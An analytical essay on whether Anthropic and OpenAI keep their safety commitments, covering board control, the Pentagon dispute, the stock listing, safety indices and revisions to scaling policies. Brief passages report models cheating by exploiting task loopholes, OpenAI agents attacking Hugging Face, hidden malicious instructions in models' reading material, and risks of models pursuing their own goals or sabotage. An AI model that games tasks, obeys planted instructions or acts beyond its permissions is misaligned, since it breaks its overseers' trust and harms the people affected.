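Samin also thinks Anthropic has neglected its 2023 promise to act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. That fits poorly with the promise, which did not treat a lack of evidence for the worst case as a reason to relax. But a remark about what he believes doesn't show that the company has broken a promise about how it behaves. Samin's stronger complaint is that Anthropic has never explained what findings would make it conclude that alignment was too hard, or what it would then do.

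Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that calling a company "untrustworthy" means very little unless the critic compares it with other labs or some standard. He thought Samin hadn't seriously considered that leaders sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and he advised readers to treat the critique as a collection of links. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said that several of the claims came from people who had lied about the company before, and that he had private information that suggested otherwise. He also said he keeps a written list of things that would make him resign. Outsiders can't check his private information or Samin's unnamed sources.

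Ngo is right that good leaders change their minds. Samin answers that honest changes of mind should go in various directions, whereas Anthropic's have consistently made it more like its competitors. This is a reasonable test of honesty, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's circumstances also changed in one direction. Models became much more expensive and rivals multiplied, so a sincere company might have drawn the same conclusion each time.

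### Who controls the company

Promises in a charter are easier to check. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It set out who would control the company on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires.

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business since 2025, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Samin points out that this purpose commits Anthropic to developing AI, which he thinks fits poorly with stopping development. The word "responsible" would give directors some legal cover for stopping, but it doesn't require them to stop. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so members of the public can't sue over it even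 if they think the company is reckless.

On top of this there are five classes of shares:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
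| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the Trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic has said that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The seven founders decide how to cast their 50.1% by majority vote, with one vote each, so Amodei would need three of the others to agree with him to outvote all other shareholders on general matters, and any four founders could do so without him.

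If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't forbid it, and as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they have no direct power to dismiss Amodei. But they could replace the directors they elect with people who shared their alarm, and the new majority could then delay the release or dismiss him. The founders couldn't block this with their 50.1%, because it doesn't count in elections for the Trust's seats. On paper, this is a serious power, and investors can't remove it by buying shares.

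It also requires trustees and directors who would recognise the danger and act. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Its appointees to the board include Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry where companies can't sell a product until a regulator accepts that it is safe. But he would depend on other people to tell him whether a model had passed its tests for good reasons.

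### Who can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The cover page is consistent with his conclusion but doesn't prove it. Anthropic states there that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also states that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which it doesn't list and which could include overruling the Trust.

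If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the same sort of people who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after that crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. An orderly vote would be better than five days of threats and secret negotiations, and it would protect the company from trustees who had bad judgment or fell under someone else's influence. But trustees are supposed to be useful when the people inside the company want to continue and shouldn't, and most of those people would lose money if the company stopped.

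The original design also had a way around the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic gave the Trust a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the number of directors the Trust could elect would grow with time and with the money the company raised. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the same arrangement and mentions no special voting power for the founders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* soon argued that Anthropic hadn't published the terms and that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), on the partly machine-written reference site Longterm Wiki, reports that before November 2025 doing so required 75% of certain voting shares or the agreement of particular groups of shareholders.

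Anthropic has kept its promise to give the Trust a majority of the board, but it has also changed the design by making the founders a second centre of power. It justifies this by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. Musk thought something similar about himself when he asked for control of OpenAI. The change weakens outside investors, which is good for safety if they are the main source of pressure to cut corners. But the founders run the company, and shielding them from shareholders also removes one group that could object to their decisions.

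Because the Trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules about independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating and governance committee.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. So the trustees may have the most authority years from now, and less during the period when Amodei says the most dangerous systems are likely to arrive.

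Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board they appoint, whereas most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sat on the company's board when OpenAI converted. But state officials can enforce OpenAI's safety conditions because it began as a charity, which Anthropic never was.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive known refusal was over how the military could use Claude. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but later negotiations over terms of use failed. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

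In February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused to back down. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government, and that they had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company under the other law by two votes to one. At the time of that ruling Anthropic was considering a further appeal, and Lin's decision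 was still in effect.

The appeals court majority's reasoning implies that the better a lab is at building its promises into its technology, the less the military can rely on it. Judge Gregory Katsas noted in the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse work the contract allowed. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what the company does, not its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply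 chain risk*.

Anthropic kept its word here under pressure from the Pentagon. That is better evidence than any essay, because the company could have ended the dispute by giving in. The contract was fairly small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was taking in $200 million in little more than a day. The designation put much more revenue at risk, since large customers also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic also made an enemy of an administration that could hurt it in other ways.

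Still, Anthropic refused to allow two uses of a model it kept selling to everyone else. It didn't have to give up the model or let a rival overtake it. Its stand may also have pleased staff and customers who dislike mass surveillance. So the dispute is good evidence that Amodei will accept a loss for a principle, but it doesn't show what he would do if the principle required Anthropic to stop developing its best system.

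### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic was less firm about where its money came from. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI's arrival, so that authoritarian governments can't overpower them or use AI to abuse human rights. That year CNBC reported that Anthropic, citing national security, had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the large stake in the company that FTX was selling in bankruptcy, but a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government bought part of it.

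In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and admitted that taking the money would probably enrich dictators. But he argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. In February 2026 MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion round.

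Amodei had not promised to refuse Gulf money, but he did set aside a concern he had argued for in public. He gave the same reason OpenAI gave in 2019, the cost of staying at the frontier. In the memo he warned that potential investors in later rounds could gain "soft power" over the company, and he proposed to take what money he could without conditions and then "hold firm if they ask".

Time inconsistency is a problem here too, since Anthropic might find it harder to resist pressure from investors once it depended on them for more funding. The share structure helps a little because the founders and the Trust can outvote any investor, but an investor could still quietly threaten to stay out of the next round. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has done this. Such a threat would also matter less now that Anthropic can raise money from the public.

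### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Amodei said the listing had strengthened both the company's finances and its "resolve to do the right thing", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

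A company with plenty of cash can survive a pause that would bankrupt a poor one. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The share sale and a private placement with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised about $107 billion more, for a total of roughly $238 billion. But The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, so its cash would cover only about a quarter of them. The rest has to come from selling Claude, borrowing or finding new investors. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Samin notes that later versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy left this out.

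Anthropic warned investors that its mission might cost them money. According to NDTV Profit, it said that pursuing the public benefit could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. The Straits Times quotes a broader warning that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also concedes the Trust and the founders may want different things from other shareholders. These warnings are standard legal precautions and don't show what Anthropic will do, but they will make it harder for investors who have read them to claim later that Anthropic cheated them by pausing for safety.

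Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He found that the filing mentioned extinction only briefly. By his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei has asked Congress to limit the speed of that kind of work. The two positions are consistent if he wants a rule that binds everyone, but investors have now paid for a plan that such a rule would slow down.

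The listing also made thousands of employees millionaires, so they now have a lot to lose, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. If the trustees want to stop and employees can help overrule them, the employees will have a strong personal reason to do so.

The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. If they keep their pledge to donate 80% of their equity, they will give away about $120 billion and have an average of about $4 billion each left. They would still control the company, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from a share with no economic value and doesn't shrink when they sell or donate their other shares.

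## Do labs founded on safety behave better, and do rivals copy them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have between them changed or broken several promises, but they could still be more careful than companies that promised less. The case for founding them depends on whether they are, and on whether they lead rivals to be more careful too. Several groups of researchers have compared the labs, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

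### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

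OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. Microsoft scored 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Scores for individual commitments varied more. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults and 17% on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

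The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect models from theft means little for them.

It is fairer to compare the large developers with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 80%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta averaged 69%, a difference of about three questions out of 30. Two researchers scored every answer separately and at first disagreed on a quarter of them, or about seven per company, so their judgement could explain some of that difference. They also scored generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms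 prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The researchers couldn't tell whether the commitments had led any company to do something it wouldn't have done anyway.

### Grades for nine companies

The differences are larger in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute organised the March 2023 letter asking labs to pause, so it isn't neutral, but it leaves the grading to seven outside experts. They assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. On a scale where 4 is an A and 1 is a D, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth with 1.32, xAI scored 0.65, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

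The three leaders did worst in the area their founders cared about most. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for their preparations against extreme risks, DeepMind got a D, and the other labs failed. The reviewers gave them credit for their research but found that none had an explicit strategy for controlling the systems it was building. Hubinger has said much the same about Anthropic.

xAI is an awkward case for anyone who thinks a founder's fear makes a lab careful. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, and xAI didn't answer the survey this time. Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks, and it did even worse, so belief in the danger may still help. Musk's belief evidently hasn't been enough.

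### What the companies put in writing

A safety framework is a lab's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. DeepMind got 20%, slightly less than Meta, which described more concrete ways that its models could cause a catastrophe and gave itself less discretion. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy.

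| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Outside the index |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Outside the index |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
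| Mistral | Did not sign | Published none | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, though not always in the same order. DeepMind leads ordinary technology companies less consistently, and it has been part of one, Google, since 2014.

### What the scores miss

All three comparisons mostly reward disclosure. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and checked whether it described a safeguard, without judging whether the safeguard would work. The Future of Life Institute also had to assume that companies' official statements were true. But xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A careful but secretive lab will score worse on such measures than one that writes well about safety.

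A company's ranking also depends on which questions are asked. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on a different index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much companies reveal about their models' data, computing power and use. IBM led the 2025 edition with 95 points out of 100, though Wang and colleagues had given it 53%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta finished in the middle, and xAI got 14.

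OpenAI is the best reason not to read too much into a high score. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index ranked it first for assessing risks, based on evidence that ended five weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. They had noticed a relevant weakness, though. OpenAI told them that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company, so that period of use went largely unexamined.

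Some newer comparisons test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one in which the startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of completing a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions that Gray Swan hid in material they were reading.

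These results partly support the rankings based on documents, because OpenAI and Anthropic again did well and xAI again did badly. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Another index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on both kinds of test and still be reckless about what it trains next.

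### How safety frameworks spread

Better behaviour by a few labs would matter much more if it changed how other labs behave. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's "race to the top" is that most of its rivals now have a safety framework too. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

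| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
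| July 2025 | The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to give its AI Office a framework |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it |

The Seoul promises were quite strong. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risk below those levels. Four more companies signed later. But by late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't published a framework, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. METR found that all 12 companies with frameworks described safeguards for releasing a model, while nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

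### Why the labs converged

One possible explanation is that rivals copied Anthropic, and OpenAI is the best example. It published its safety framework three months after Anthropic did, when no law required one. But the British government had asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic and four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which were not founded for safety, published theirs only after promising governments they would.

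The first labs to adopt frameworks also had people in common. Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had all worked at OpenAI, and Irving went on to DeepMind. Researchers who have worked together may well arrive at the same solution without one company deliberately copying another. But shared staff can't easily explain why Amazon or Nvidia has a framework.

Outside advisers probably mattered too. If METR introduced the idea, Anthropic deserves credit for trying it first but not for inventing it. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24% and came third in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, ahead of Meta and DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. G42's result may show that a company can get good safety rules from advisers without being founded on safety, or only that SaferAI's advice matches its own scoring.

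Pressure from governments best explains the timing, since so many companies published their policies just as the Seoul deadline arrived. But governments needed something to ask for, and lawmakers could point to Anthropic and OpenAI as proof that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business. The most likely explanation is that METR supplied the idea, Anthropic tried it, and governments spread it to most of the others. This is a real influence on the industry, but it depends much more on governments than Amodei's race to the top does.

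### Did rivals copy the expensive parts?

Demanding safeguards take more effort than publishing a safety framework, so they are a better test of whether labs copy each other. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in making biological and chemical weapons, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, also without being sure they were necessary. This is good evidence that frameworks can change what labs do, but weaker evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because their models had reached similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI was following its own policy.

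Elsewhere, companies haven't copied even fairly cheap ideas. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing version of every practice would score 54%, but the median score was 18%. For governance, the figures were 75% and 20%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive in charge of these risks, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, clearly gave a board committee the final say. Adding an executive or a committee costs far less than delaying a model, so cost alone doesn't explain why so few companies have done it.

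If rivals were catching up, the gap between their grades and the leaders' should also shrink, but it grew. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind averaged 2.35 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and 2.32 in the July 2026 edition. The average of the other five companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Meta improved, but xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. The editions are slightly hard to compare because the institute added indicators on military use and major incidents, and seven months is a short time. Even so, the widening gap is evidence against a race to the top.

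### Whether weakening spreads too

A lab can also set a bad example by making its safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own framework might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI added an exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and made its promise to pause depend partly on its competitors.

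The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if other labs did not. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That may overstate Anthropic's influence, since OpenAI and DeepMind had loosened their frameworks a year earlier and all the labs faced the same competition. But if Anthropic's example led other labs to adopt safety frameworks, it may also have led them to back away from these promises.

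Another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies don't go quite that far, but it is still worrying that they describe circumstances in which a lab might proceed with weaker safeguards than it once promised.

Stelling and colleagues point out that standards can also slip in a less obvious way, because several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer. Suppose every lab may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. Each release that uses the full allowance raises the limit for the next, so seven in a row would nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any lab breaking the rule.

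The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a lab can resist such changes when it wants to.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Governments have since moved faster. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and Congress has three serious bills that would let officials block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Laws can set a minimum that labs can't go below to match a rival. But California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which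 also gives companies a reason to promise less.

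## Will a lab stop when its own tests say it should?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised in writing to hold back in certain circumstances. They made their strongest promises when those circumstances seemed far off, and have since weakened them or stopped mentioning them. In 2026 both companies halted some of their work, mostly because something had gone wrong rather than because a written rule required it.

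### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

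No other lab has promised to give up as much as OpenAI, since keeping this promise would mean letting a competitor win the industry's biggest prize. But OpenAI would decide which competitors counted as safety-conscious and how close they were to building the technology. In November 2026, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He could sincerely say that about any rival until the race was over, so the clause could easily go unused.

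In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, along with the cap on investors' profits, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap has since gone, and the clause is missing from the new principles Altman published in April (*Our principles*, 2026). Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026), but the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the promise. In the new principles, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he didn't say what would trigger one.

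OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more practical rule. Under the April 2025 version, if a model reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added an exception in the same version, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

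### Anthropic's original rule

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and protections against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

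To avoid passing a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous. A model just below the trigger could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have only about two-thirds of that dangerous amount. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

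A pause wouldn't have cut off Anthropic's income, because customers would have kept the models they already had. The company also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford one. It allowed itself an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

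Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

### How the rule loosened

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year. According to the company's log of revisions, one round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and widened the emergency exception to cover any developer about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

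On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. But anyone who read the old wording as covering such insiders would have expected the company to delay the model rather than change the wording.

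The next difficult case was Claude Opus 4.6. One threshold in the policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new version didn't include that threshold.

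### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund compared the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. They found that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. They also found that the stronger protections needed for more dangerous models had become recommendations for the whole industry, and that Anthropic would adopt these only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

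Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover models it uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risks, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund thought no other frontier company did this in a structured way.

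Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can. Version 3.2 strengthened outside control a little by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, shows how the new approach works at the most serious threshold, the automation of AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI's contribution doubles the rate of progress. For example, if developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of training in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold.

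If that happens, Anthropic plans to monitor all its internal AI development, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish externally reviewed reports. These steps, which it plans to take even if it acts alone, do not include a pause. It recommends that any developer in this position also make a strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. But it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

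This threshold may not be far off. In November 2026, after looking at Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that help from AI was the main reason. The policy uses a slightly different measure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of carrying out the policy, promised a report on where Anthropic stands against it.

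### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its founders had used the same argument to justify starting the company, and Anthropic was now applying it to a promise they made later.

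Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) presents the change as correcting a design flaw and gives more specific reasons than the company does.

He expected that the next levels would require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by governments. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and he saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years. He also didn't think a pause would persuade others to stop, and he thought some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity.

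A pause might also fail to alarm the public, because a company could be in what he calls a "grey zone", where it can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. A company that stopped at that point might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

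Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that he expects it to be easier to report risks honestly when a test result can't force a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause and badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

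That is a valuable admission from someone in a position to know, but it supports more than one remedy. If a rule about stopping biases the people who run the tests, a lab could drop the rule, as Anthropic did, or let someone else run the tests and decide what the results mean.

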